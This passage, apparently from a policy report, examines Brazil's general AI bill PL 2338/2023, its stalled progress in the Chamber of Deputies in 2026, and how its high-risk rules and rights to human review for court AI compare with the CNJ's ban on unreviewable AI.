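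As in the Acre case, Brazil's ban would have stopped none of these three orders, because people could change all the AI text.

### Brazil's general AI bill

Congress could give the ban a firmer basis than a CNJ resolution. The Senate passed a general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, in December 2024, and the bill has been in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, since 2025. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed a vote until there was an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The bill's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still drafting his report at that point (Correio do Povo, 2026, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still described him as rapporteur in late August, during the election campaign.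 The Chamber does not seem to have voted on the bill yet.

The Senate's version borrows from both European techniques. It classes AI that helps judges investigate facts and apply the law as high-risk, but only where it poses a risk to individual freedoms and the democratic rule of law, and it excludes tools for administrative work. Courts using high-risk systems would have to assess their impact and provide for human supervision. People affected would have the right to an explanation, to contest the result and to human review, though the right to human review would depend on the context, the risk and the state of the technology.

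This could be an improvement on Resolution 615 for litigants. A pensioner could ask for human review herself, without waiting for the bar association to petition the National Committee. The law would also bind the Supreme Federal Court, which the CNJ's ban does not cover. But a court might argue that an ordinary dispute over a bank loan poses no risk to individual freedoms or the rule of law. The tool that drafted the judgment in her case would then not be high-risk, and she would lose those rights.

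The Senate's list of forbidden systems has no equivalent of the CNJ's ban on AI that people cannot review. If the bill passed in that form, the CNJ's ban would still be needed for low-risk tools, such as a transcription program that nobody can correct. The Chamber may change the bill, and any changes would have to go back to the Senate.
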